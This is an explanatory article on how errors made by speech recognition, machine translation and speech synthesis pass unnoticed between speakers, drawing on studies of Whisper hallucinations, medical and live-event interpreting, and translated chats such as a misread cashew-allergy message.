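# How People Catch Errors Made by Speech Recognition, Translation and Synthetic Speech Between Them

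## What the machine does between two speakers, and what each can see

When two people share no language, or when one of them cannot hear or cannot speak, software can carry messages between them. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. Machine translation (MT) converts text or speech from one language into another, and speech synthesis produces spoken audio from text or another representation. An app that translates a conversation across a pharmacy counter may use all three. A captioning service needs only ASR, and a device that speaks typed sentences aloud needs only speech synthesis. An intermediary is any automatic system that transcribes, translates or voices a message between two people. The source is what the sender said or wrote, and the output is what the intermediary delivered to the recipient.

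Communication researchers put these systems in a wider class, AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages. The definition includes spelling correction, suggested e-mail replies and Google Translate, which they describe as a mediator serving both sender and receiver. It excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because there is no second person, and it also excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed. They compare systems partly by how much the system changes a message and how far it works without the sender's supervision. Translation is extreme in both respects, since it replaces every word and the sender often cannot read the result.

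Machine interpreting is speech translation done while people are talking, with no chance to revise the output before it is delivered. Lu and Fantinuoli (2025), in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, use the term for both written and spoken output, so it covers translated subtitles at a lecture. Engineers mostly call machine interpreting "speech translation".

Most people who use these tools have no language professional at hand. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite a 2021 estimate of more than one billion machine translation users, 99.97% of them not professional translators. They also report that in a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals, 33% had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services. Few had formal training,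 and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. The 33% covers every kind of translation, so it does not show how many held a live conversation through a machine. Some machine translation is also covert, so people reading a multilingual website or using another application may not know that a machine produced the text.

### One sentence through the chain

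Suppose a pharmacist says in English, "You can't take these tablets with milk," to a customer who speaks only Spanish. In the traditional design, which engineers call a cascade, the sentence passes through three separate programs.

The first program samples the sound wave, stores the samples as numbers and converts them into a record of how much energy the sound carries at each frequency from moment to moment. It must then turn this record into letters, although it has far more slices of sound than the sentence has letters and nothing marks where one letter stops and the next begins. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* explains one widely used solution. The model picks a letter or a blank symbol for every short slice of sound, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Without a blank between the two n's, "dinner" would come out as "diner". This type of method can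 produce text while the speaker is still talking. The main alternative is more accurate but needs the whole recording before it starts, so live transcription tends to be less accurate. The output is a line of English text that does not record the pharmacist's tone of voice.

The second program receives only that line of text and translates it as "No puede tomar estas pastillas con leche." The third turns the Spanish text into audio, in either a stock voice or an imitation of the pharmacist's.

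*UniSS* (2025), a speech translation project, built a chain of this kind as a baseline for its own system. It used Whisper for recognition, Meta's NLLB-200, which covers 200 languages, for translation, and CosyVoice 2 for synthesis. Errors from the early stages, especially recognition, tended to carry through to the later ones. In the pharmacist's sentence, for example, if the recogniser writes "can" for "can't", the translator will translate the wrong sentence correctly and the synthesiser will pronounce it clearly, because neither has the recording to check it against. The design has always had this weakness. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces the design's history from early modular systems, including one for travellers' conversations, to today's neural versions.

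### Systems that skip the text

A cascade leaves two readable texts behind, one in each language. Newer designs remove one or both.

The milder change merges recognition and translation. The model turns English speech directly into Spanish text, without producing an English transcript, and a synthesiser reads the Spanish aloud. The more radical change is to translate speech directly into speech. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes two main methods. One predicts a spectrogram of the translated speech, which is a picture of its frequencies over time; Translatotron was the first system to do this end to end. The other predicts a string of discrete sound units, which work roughly like letters but which no person can read. Developers adopted speech-to-speech translation to shorten the delay and to keep the speaker's rhythm, melody and voice, which are lost in a plain transcript.

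In its pure form such a system produces no text in any language. The pharmacist cannot check whether it recognized her words correctly, and a bilingual colleague who arrives a minute later has nothing to read. Many recent models do produce text, however. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, tested four end-to-end models and could score the text that each one produced alongside its speech. Because that text is the translation, it would help the customer or a bilingual bystander if the product displayed it, but it would not help a pharmacist who reads only English.

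It is doubtful that dropping the transcript improves the translation. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) compared systems that turn speech into translated text. Cascades generally did better, and only one direct system kept up with them. Lu and Fantinuoli, however, point to direct systems that equalled or beat their cascaded counterparts. Koudounas and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 1,248 combinations of system and language. The best and worst designs differed by more than 30% on naturalness and on preservation of the speaker's voice, but only by a few points on translation quality. Much of their material was read aloud from prepared sentences, which is easier to handle than talk across a counter. Still, a buyer who needs a record to check would probably lose little accuracy by choosing a system that keeps its transcripts.

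Lu and Fantinuoli note that evaluators still score end-to-end systems mainly by running speech recognition on the spoken output and grading the transcript. The speech recognition can add errors that were not in the spoken output.

### Adequacy, fluency and word error rate

Two qualities of a translation matter here, and a translation can have one without the other. Adequacy is how well the output keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how natural the output sounds, whatever it means. "Puede tomar estas pastillas con leche" is fluent Spanish but tells the customer that milk is fine, while "No poder tomar este pastillas con leche" is broken Spanish but still conveys the warning. A Spanish speaker can judge the fluency of either sentence unaided, but she can't judge its adequacy without knowing what the pharmacist said.

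For speech recognition the standard measure is word error rate. An evaluator lines up the machine's transcript with a reference, normally a transcript that a person made by hand, and counts the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other:

Word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

The pharmacist's sentence has seven words. If the recogniser writes "can" for "can't", that one substitution reverses a medical instruction, and the word error rate is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. Writing "those" for "these" gives the same rate, although it changes nothing that matters.

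A high word error rate can even be safer than a low one, because the errors can be easier to notice. The textbook chapter gives the example of a real 13-word telephone utterance about a portable phone left upstairs. The machine made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for an error rate of 76.9%. (The rate can pass 100% because insertions count.) The transcript, which includes "form of stores last night", is such obvious nonsense that a reader would ask again. Researchers broadly agree that a measure should give more weight to the words that carry content, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, but they have not settled on one that suits every use. Calculating word error rate also requires a reference transcript, which nobody has at the pharmacy counter.

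### Who can see or hear what

The customer's position is common. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, observe that lay users often have little or no command of at least one of the two languages. This is the source language when they want the gist of a foreign text, and the target language when they are trying to communicate. Errors are easiest to find for someone who has the source and the output and understands both. The table shows who that could be in four settings. Its assumptions are that in the two translated settings the sender and recipient share no language, that the bystander is in the room with at least one of them, and that the later reviewer knows both languages but has only what someone stored.

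| Setting | Part of the message | Sender | Recipient | Bilingual bystander | Later reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated chat | Source: typed text | Reads it | Cannot read it, even if the app shows it | Reads it on the sender's screen | Reads it if the log keeps originals |
| | Intermediate transcript | None exists | None exists | None exists | None exists |
| | Output: translated text | Cannot read it, even if the app shows it | Reads it | Reads it on the recipient's screen | Reads it if the log keeps translations |
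| Translated speech | Source: voice | Knows what she said | Hears it, does not understand it | Hears and understands it | Needs a recording |
| | Intermediate transcript, if the system makes one | Reads it if the app shows it | Cannot read it | Reads it if the app shows it | Reads it if the system saved it |
| | Output: synthetic voice | Hears it, does not understand it | Hears and understands it | Hears and understands it | Needs a recording |
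| Captions in one language | Source: voice | Knows what she said | Hears it partly or not at all | Hears it | Needs a recording |
| | Intermediate transcript | Same as the output | Same as the output | Same as the output | Same as the output |
| | Output: caption text | Reads it if her own screen shows it | Reads it | Reads it if a screen is in view | Reads it if the system saved it |
| Text voiced by a machine | Source: typed text | Reads it | Does not see it | Reads it if beside the sender | Reads it if the device saved it |
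| | Intermediate transcript | None exists | None exists | None exists | None exists |
| | Output: synthetic voice | Hears it, if she can hear and is within earshot | Hears it | Hears it | Needs a recording |

In the two translated settings, neither party can compare the source with the output. A visible transcript gives the sender a partial check. The pharmacist could use it to catch "can't" transcribed as "can" in English, but not to check the Spanish translation. A speaker being captioned knows enough to correct the captions at once, but she may be unable to see them or too busy talking to check them. With a machine voice, the sender may be unable to hear the result.

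A reviewer can check only what someone chose to store. If the captions were saved without the audio, a fluent mistake looks like the text around it. Even with both the audio and the captions, a reviewer may miss an error. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) makes the general point that people must notice an AI system's choice before they can judge or undo it, and that they often miss things in plain view.

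### How people check understanding without a machine

People who talk directly also mishear each other constantly, and they have quick ways of dealing with it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term "grounding" for the work people do together to establish that a partner has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" and says no only after he says yeah. On their account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it, even though he uttered it in full. A contribution to conversation has two phases: one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

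Listeners can give evidence that they have understood by nodding, saying "uh huh", continuing to pay attention, or replying in a way that fits what came before. When exact wording matters, people ask for more evidence. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, so the operator could confirm or correct it.

Repair is what people do to fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), the classic description, distinguishes the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. In one of its transcripts, a speaker asks whether last night was the first time the listener had met Mrs Kelly. After a second's silence the listener asks "Met whom?", the speaker repeats the name, and the listener says yes.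 The listener started this repair and the speaker completed it. More often, speakers start and complete a repair themselves, breaking off and rephrasing within the same turn. When a listener starts a repair, it is usually in the very next turn, with "Huh?", a question word, a repetition of part of what was said, or "You mean" and a guess. Repair does not require a mistake, since searching for a forgotten name also counts, and many audible mistakes are never repaired.

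*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research across widely separated languages that found people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian adds that an AI system that rewrites messages cannot notice its own misreadings, so the two people have to catch them.

The speakers' usual evidence of understanding now refers to a different sentence for each of them. If the customer hears that she can take the tablets with milk, she understands the Spanish perfectly, nods and says thank you. The pharmacist takes the nod as acceptance of the warning she gave. Neither has a reason to ask "with what?" Clark and Brennan list reviewability, whether the recipient can return to a message later, among the properties of a medium that shape grounding, and speech has almost none. Translated chat keeps the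 words on the screen, so a bilingual colleague could still find the mistake if the log holds both versions.

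## How recognition, translation and synthesis change a message

Each stage of a translating chain makes its own kinds of mistake. Some leave a trace, meaning something in the output that looks or sounds wrong even to a recipient who doesn't know the source. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a transcript containing "orchestra violence", which a reader will easily guess should be "orchestra violins". A recogniser that drops the "not" from a sentence leaves no such trace for the reader to work from.

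### Misheard, missing and added words

Because word error rate counts every error equally, it can rate a transcript that reverses the speaker's meaning as better than one that preserves it. In *SMART*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an example from a TED talk in which the speaker said, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One commercial recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans, left out "not". Another, Doubao Filetrans, kept "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start. The first transcript has one error in twelve words, a rate of 8.33%, and the second has two, a rate of 16.67%.

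Gu and colleagues propose a measure that counts only the errors that change the meaning. It splits the transcript and the reference into short matching segments, and a language model uses the surrounding sentences to assess each mismatch. They ran seven recognisers on Mandarin lessons and English TED talks. Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans had an overall error rate of 9.64% and a rate of 3.60% for errors that changed the meaning. Doubao Filetrans had rates of 11.13% and 3.42%. Roughly a third of the errors in these two systems, the most accurate of the seven, changed the meaning, compared with about two thirds for version 3 of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser. Measured against the majority vote of five people, the language model was right in 86% of the cases it flagged as changing the meaning, and it found 83% of the cases it should have flagged.

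A speech recogniser's error rate depends heavily on the recording. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven widely used systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On clean English recordings, the average word error rate was 4.1% for sentences read aloud and 19.9% for conversation. They then damaged the recordings in controlled ways, for example with echo or telephone compression. For conversation in English, Japanese and Korean, error rates rose most when they added three or five bursts of steady noise, each under half a second long, between stretches of speech. The English rate rose to 87.6%, and the Japanese rate, which counts characters instead of words, rose from 19.7% to 138.7%. A rate above 100% means that systems added text. One or two unstable systems could account for much of such an average. The same noise raised the rate for English read aloud only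 to 6.7%, but talk across a counter is conversation and has gaps where such noise can fall.

Tay and colleagues also cut recordings off in mid-sentence, as an app does when it stops recording too early. Recognisers are trained mostly on complete sentences, so they may add a likely ending. If the app cuts a speaker off after "delete", the transcript could read "delete all".

### Sentences nobody spoke

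A hallucination is output with no basis in the source, and a recogniser can hallucinate whole sentences. The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from spring 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues put 13,140 short recordings through Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The researchers ran the recordings twice and looked for passages that changed between runs, because invented text tended to come out differently each time.

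Invented text appeared in 1.4% of the transcripts. In 38% of these cases it was harmful because it described violence, gave people false names or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster or a website. One speaker was unsure what a boy in a story was going to do with an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings. The rate of invention was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and inventions were more likely in recordings with long stretches of silence. The true rates were probably higher, since the method missed any invention that came out the same both times a recording was transcribed.

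By December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had previously done so. Koenecke and colleagues also ran those 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the other services, because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed and would have missed any on which only the others failed.

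Newer recognisers from other companies do have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a project on recognising whispered speech, tested several of them on noise files that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did for 29.3%. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports much lower rates, between 0.007% and 1.8%, for five recent systems, including a version of Qwen3-ASR. But it used speech benchmarks, and it counted a transcript as hallucinated only if it was more than 50% longer than the correct transcript and shared almost no words with it. The umbrella transcript would not count, because it begins with what the speaker really said.

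Speech recognition systems can invent words when a recording contains no speech, because of how they generate text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that the part of Whisper that produces the transcript is a language model, which picks each word based on the audio and the words before it. When the audio contains no speech, the model can rely only on the earlier words and its training to produce fluent text. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3, which users still download about 4.6 million times a month, without a voice detector. It produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of empty-room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a lower figure of 40.3% from an earlier test on sounds without speech, and lists typical results, including repeated acknowledgements, fillers and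 phrases from subtitles. Many products put a voice detector in front of the model, so their users should see fewer invented words.

A recogniser that invents less text over noise can also miss more real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included extra non-speech audio, produced words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases in a test of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the original, and it returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech, so a customer's "no, no, no" might be missing from the transcript. Zolkepli got a better balance by training Whisper to suppress stock phrases over noise but transcribe the same phrases when a voice speaks them. Inventions over empty-room noise fell to 2.4%, and recovery of the spoken phrases rose to 82.7%, although the voices in that test were synthetic.

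In a translated conversation, the risk of invented speech is greatest when nobody is talking. For example, if the microphone stays open while a customer searches her bag for a prescription, she may hear a Spanish sentence that the pharmacist never said.

### Fluent sentences with a different meaning

The translator adds its own errors to those it receives from the recogniser. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from two commercial services that interpreted a live event in Warsaw. A speaker told a story in Polish about a couple who take a Japanese woman's child away to America. The Polish verb can mean "take away", "receive" or "collect", depending on context. One service produced "They receive the Japanese", and the other "They pick up the Japanese". The first service also changed the woman's sex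 mid-sentence: "she, out of grief, out of desperation, he commits suicide."

Korybski and colleagues attribute the "he" to gender bias and a failure to use context. A simpler cause may be that Polish verbs often appear without a pronoun, so a system that translates a sentence in pieces as it arrives would have to guess the pronoun for the last piece.

Other changes were smaller. The speaker's view that a film was equally well known became "equally familiar to me", which describes the speaker's own knowledge of the film rather than its fame. Marlon Brando became "Marlone Branda", apparently because Polish adds case endings to foreign names. At another point, one service reduced a whole English sentence to the Polish word for "one".

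Machines can also get drug names and figures wrong in medical conversations. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *There’s not an APP for That*, put doctors' remarks through Google Translate and found omissions, wrong medicine names and, at times, opposite meanings. They do not count these types separately, but the remarks show how errors could affect treatment. One doctor tells a patient with diabetes what to do if a blood sugar reading is below 80. If a machine turned 80 into 180 (an invented example), the patient might treat a high reading as a low one. Another doctor says that a patient who is doing fine at home probably doesn't need much change in medication, which would become advice to change it if the translation dropped the negation.

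Translation can also change tone. English has one word for "you", but Spanish has a familiar form and a polite one, so the machine must choose. If it picks the familiar form, the customer will probably think the pharmacist is being familiar.

### Hesitations and false starts

People's speech is full of disfluencies, such as "um" and "uh", repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, paid people to translate 80 remarks from English telephone calls into eight languages with the disfluencies left in, then tested machines on the same remarks. Annotators marked 3,154 errors in the output of four systems of different designs. The largest category was deletion, with 1,098 cases in which the machine left out a disfluency. The machine added an extra disfluency or substituted one of a different type in only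 446 cases. The systems generally preserved meaning better than manner of speaking.

Züfle and colleagues accept that live captions and simultaneous interpreting usually call for a fluent version of what was said, because disfluencies take effort to read or hear. When the researchers put disfluencies back into cleaned transcripts one type at a time, fillers such as "um" and "you know" had no measurable effect on translation quality, but false starts and self-corrections lowered an automatic quality score by three to four points.

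At the Warsaw event, the lecturer was quoting an American claim in English. She began with "America is...", said "sorry", and corrected herself to "The Pacific is our ocean." One service's Polish translation meant "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean." The accredited interpreters left out the false start and delivered the corrected sentence. Korybski and colleagues counted ten improvements of this kind by the human interpreters for every one by the machines.

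To find out what listeners lose when hesitations are removed, Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to name the emotions in the 80 original remarks. Different people judged each remark as a recording, as an exact transcript and as a transcript without disfluencies. Removing the disfluencies from the transcript raised the perceived intensity of sadness by 0.29 and of fear by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. In the most extreme case, a remark about pirated goods drew negative labels 23% of the time as a recording, 60% as an exact transcript and 94% as a clean one. The average effects were small, and under a second way of sorting the labels, the exact transcript had the largest share of negative ones, not the clean one. A more reliable finding was that people agreed more about the speaker's feelings when they read the clean version (67% of the time, against 61% for the other two), because it left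 less to interpret. Everyone in this part of the study worked in English, so it gives only indirect evidence about someone listening to a translation.

In a pharmacy, losing a speaker's hesitation may have more practical consequences. A customer who hears "You can, um, I think you can take these with milk" has a reason to ask again, which disappears if the system outputs "You can take these with milk." Some systems keep more of the hesitation if the user asks. Google's Gemini came closer to the human translations in every language when the prompt told it to preserve disfluencies, but Microsoft's Phi-4 did worse in most languages with that instruction.

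### What the synthetic voice adds and removes

The synthesiser in a cascade receives text and has to decide how to say anything the text leaves ambiguous. "5/6" may be a date or a fraction, and the spelling of a new drug's name may not show how to pronounce it. A synthesiser can also read out marks that should not be spoken, as when one of the Warsaw services began a sentence with the word "dot".

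Lost emphasis is harder to detect. If the pharmacist says "You can't take *these* tablets with milk", she implies that some other tablets are fine. The transcript is the same wherever the stress falls, so a cascade loses the emphasis.

Synthetic speech also sounds equally confident throughout. The recogniser may have rated "can" only slightly more likely than "can't", or the pharmacist may have been guessing, but the customer hears the same steady voice either way. Züfle and colleagues warn that dubbing without disfluencies can make speakers seem more confident than they were.

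The table shows which errors leave detectable signs. Most examples are invented variations on the pharmacist's warning, with the Spanish output translated into English.

| Stage | Change | Example | Trace for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Plausible substitution | "can" for "can't" | None |
| Recognition | Implausible substitution | "cabinets" for "tablets" | Yes, the sentence is odd |
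| Recognition | Deletion | "with milk" disappears, so the warning becomes a ban on the tablets | None |
| Recognition | Insertion | "these two tablets" for "these tablets" | None |
| Recognition | Hallucinated stock phrase | "Thank you for watching" | Yes, it is out of place |
| Recognition | Hallucinated advice | "Take them before bed" | None |
| Recognition or translation | Lost hesitation | "um, I think" disappears | None |
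| Translation | Omission | One of two warnings is missing | None, unless the output is strangely short |
| Translation | Lost negation | "You can take these tablets with milk" | None |
| Translation | Wrong number | 180 for 80 | Only if the figure is absurd |
| Translation | Wrong name | "Marlone Branda" | Yes, if the recipient knows the name |
| Translation | Changed pronoun | "he" for "she" | Only if it clashes with the rest |
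| Translation | Changed tone | Familiar "you" for polite "you" | Audible, but it sounds like the speaker's choice |
| Synthesis | Mispronunciation | An unrecognisable drug name | Usually |
| Synthesis | Punctuation read aloud | "dot" | Yes |
| Synthesis | Lost emphasis | No stress on "these" | None |

A trace only makes it possible to notice an error, and people may still miss it.

### How errors add up over a consultation

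Even low error rates add up along a chain. Suppose that the recogniser changes the meaning of 3% of turns, the translator 4% and the synthesiser 1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three kinds of error occur independently. A turn then arrives intact only if it gets through all three stages:

0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.922

About 7.8% of turns therefore arrive altered, or about three in a consultation of 40 turns. The chance that all 40 arrive intact is 0.922⁴⁰, or about 4%.

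In practice, the stages are not independent. A turn with a mumbled drug name is hard for the recogniser and probably for the translator too, so errors tend to fall on the same turns. If the translator also spoils every turn that the recogniser or synthesiser spoils, only 4% of turns arrive altered, fewer than two in 40. If no two errors fall on the same turn, the figure is 8%. With the three rates fixed, the total must lie between these limits, so assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case.

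But the rates may change in use. The translator's 4% might come from tests on clean text, while in use it receives a recogniser's text, with missing commas and leftover false starts. Suppose 20% of turns contain a slip of this kind, harmless in itself, and the translator changes the meaning of 12% of those turns. The share of altered turns then rises to about 9.3%, or nearly four in 40. The share can also fall, because a translator sometimes picks the right word from context despite an error in the transcript.

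Errors in different turns are also related, because the same accent, background noise or drug name can affect a whole consultation. An average of three altered turns may therefore mean that many consultations have none and a few have a dozen. In the English conversation that Tay and colleagues measured, a change in the recording alone raised the share of wrong words from 19.9% to 87.6%.

### Machines and interpreters on the same speech

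Human interpreters make errors too, and two recent studies gave people and machines the same material. Korybski and colleagues ran theirs in June 2025 at the University of Warsaw. The event had an introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English, and questions and answers in both languages. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union's institutions, two final-year interpreting students and two commercial services all interpreted it at the same time. Two evaluators then counted omissions, additions, substitutions and grammatical errors in samples totalling 2,073 source words.

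| Version | Errors | Source words per error |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited interpreters | 11 | 188 |
| Students | 27 | 77 |
| First service | 53 | 39 |
| Second service | 51 | 41 |

A wrong article and a reversed meaning each count as one error in these totals, but Korybski and colleagues report that serious errors made up a larger share of the machines' total. The evaluators worked from files sorted by version, so they probably knew whose output they were marking. The sample was also small, with one event and two interpreters in each group. The researchers treat the result as a snapshot of June 2025 because such services can change within months.

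Feinberg and colleagues made the comparison in medicine, in a preprint from March 2026 that had not been peer reviewed. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech, 33 to 140 words long, from recordings in outpatient clinics. An investigator spoke each passage into Google Translate, and qualified medical interpreters translated the same passages. The abstract mentions seven languages, but the methods and results list six, which makes 84 translations by the app and 84 by interpreters. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated them all back into English. Two bilingual researchers compared these versions with the originals, and a clinician judged which errors mattered clinically, without knowing whether they came from the app or from a person.

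The clinician found clinically significant errors in 28 of the app's translations (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' (4.8%). The app's rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The gap was smaller for linguistic errors, which appeared in 28 of the app's translations and 17 of the interpreters'. In Amharic, the interpreters made linguistic errors in 9 of 14 passages and the app in 6. The linguistic count probably leaves out passages that the researchers marked as only partially wrong, since for Burmese it is lower than the clinical count.

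The preprint's significance tests do not match its error counts. It uses McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same items. With 28 clinical errors for one method and 4 for the other, the test statistic cannot exceed 24, but the preprint reports 45.07. The clinical gap would still be significant if calculated correctly, but the linguistic gap might not. The study also tested only one app and relied on one clinician's judgement. Neither study let the interpreters stop the speaker and ask what she meant, as they can in a consultation.

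The medical figures also allow a rough check on the invented rates in the chain. The passages averaged 78.5 words, perhaps the length of five ordinary turns. If 7.8% of turns arrive altered, the chance of at least one alteration in five turns is about 33%, which happens to match the app's overall result. The same calculation, run backwards from each language group's result, gives about 3% of turns altered for Spanish and Vietnamese and about 11% for the other four languages.

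## Why speakers and listeners miss translation errors

People who cannot read the source judge a translation by whether it is fluent, whether the reply to it makes sense, and whether the conversation is going smoothly. It is reasonable to rely on these cues because they usually accompany an accurate translation. But none of them involves comparing the translation with the source, so a wrong translation that makes sense can meet all three.

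*Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022) studied 19 text chats in which one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a Nigerian language for which developers have very little training data. The English speaker played a landlord, client or parent, and their partner played the tenant, cleaner or prospective nanny. Each pair had to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet. The summer 2021 version of Google Translate translated every message, and participants saw their partner's messages only in translation. They could mark a confusing message with an emoji, which their partner did not see.

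Afterwards the researchers interviewed each participant and went through the transcript, which now showed the originals beside the translations. Of the 628 turns, 236 (38%) had caused miscommunication or needed correction. This figure includes messages that participants found confusing at the time and awkward translations that they understood but later corrected, so it is not a count of hidden errors. Robertson and Díaz say that people rarely thought they had understood a message when they had not, but they give no number.

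The researchers probably missed some misunderstandings. Their interviews with people who had written in English focused on messages already marked as confusing, so an English speaker who had misread a message without noticing was less likely to find out. The people who wrote in the other languages also knew English and could sometimes guess the original phrase behind a literal translation, which a customer who knew no English could not do.

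### The cashew allergy

In one of the chats, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had looked after children with allergies and was trained to use an EpiPen, an emergency adrenaline injector. The nanny understood the Igbo translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this as confirmation that he could deal with a severe allergy, and moved on. At the start of his interview, the nanny said he had understood everything. He realised his mistake when he saw the transcript.

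The nanny and the parent each had some evidence that the exchange had worked. The nanny had read something a parent might well say, and the parent had received a reply that answered the question. But the reply fitted two questions, one about allergies and one about stubbornness.

The one weak clue was that the reply didn't mention EpiPen training, which the parent had asked about. Robertson and Díaz acknowledge that a real parent might have asked again. No child is at risk in a role play, so people may accept less evidence than they would in real life.

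### Fluent sentences

Participants in the chats often assumed that fluent translations were accurate. One English speaker felt able to understand the Spanish-speaking partner "a hundred percent of the time". Another received a message in which the Tagalog phrase "Sige po" ("Okay") was untranslated. Because the rest of the message was fluent, he wondered whether the phrase was slang from another generation.

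Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested the effect of fluency on 452 visitors to Planet Word, a museum in Washington. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message about a place in the museum and an English translation. They rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and said how confident they were. Then they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

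The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle contained errors. One group of visitors saw fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a sentence about a stringed instrument. A second group saw changes of meaning that did not affect the choice either. The third group saw changes of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one example, the Spanish speaker had stepped on letters and signs in many languages on the floor near a lift. The translation began with "Write" instead, and the wrong picture showed a wall of handwritten sticky notes.

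Most of the visitors, 353 of the 452, knew some Spanish. They noticed fluency errors but not changes in meaning, and they chose the wrong picture more often when the translation pointed to it. The 36 highly proficient visitors noticed every kind of error. The 63 who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any, even though English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers checked their materials beforehand. That last result is surprising, but the evidence is weak because each of the three conditions included only about 21 of these visitors.

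Visitors with less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but the kind of error had no detectable effect on anyone's confidence, and people were about as confident when the translation misled them as when it was correct. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors without good Spanish relied on faulty translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they believed them. The task may partly explain this, since visitors had to pick a picture and could not ask the Spanish speaker what she meant. A customer in a pharmacy can ask the speaker to clarify if something prompts her to.

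The errors also slightly affected how willing people were to use the translator again. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 2.81 after the clumsy sentences, 2.90 after the misleading ones and 3.00 after changes of meaning that did no harm. Only the last figure differed significantly from the others, so a clumsy but harmless sentence reduced trust about as much as an error that sent people to the wrong place. The visitors knew about the misleading errors only because the researchers told them when they had chosen wrongly. Nobody does that in most conversations, so people probably lose trust in a translator over clumsy wording but not over fluent errors.

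Visitors whose translations had misled them were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but without good Spanish they could not find the right answer that way. The museum task was easier than most live conversations, since visitors had the Spanish in front of them and could take their time. Xiao and colleagues add that study volunteers may look at translations more carefully than most users do.

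### Replies that seem to fit

A sender usually judges a translation by the reply. This works badly because people are good at giving suitable replies to messages they haven't understood. In the chats that Robertson and Díaz collected, the most common response to a confusing passage was to ignore it and answer the rest, and guessing was also common.

One Tagalog speaker received a translation that seemed to mean that a roof could not be used on Sundays. The speaker could not make sense of it and replied with a general question about when they could start. To the sender, a question like that looks like the next step in the discussion. Two English speakers playing landlords learned from their tenants that there was a leak but could not work out how serious it was. People had answered each partly understood message well enough to keep the chat going, but the details had been lost.

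Guesses can be harder to detect than vague answers because the person guessing may not realize they are guessing. An Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, and the translation read "I have a night time." The partner took this to mean that nights suited the speaker, thought the wording was only slightly off, and carried on. Neither discovered the mistake. It did no harm here, but in a real job interview an employer might have assigned him night shifts.

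### Conversations that seem to flow

People also judge translations by how the whole conversation feels, and two speakers can disagree about that. After one English–Igbo chat, the Igbo speaker called it smooth and free of confusion, but his partner said she "would be super frustrated" in real life.

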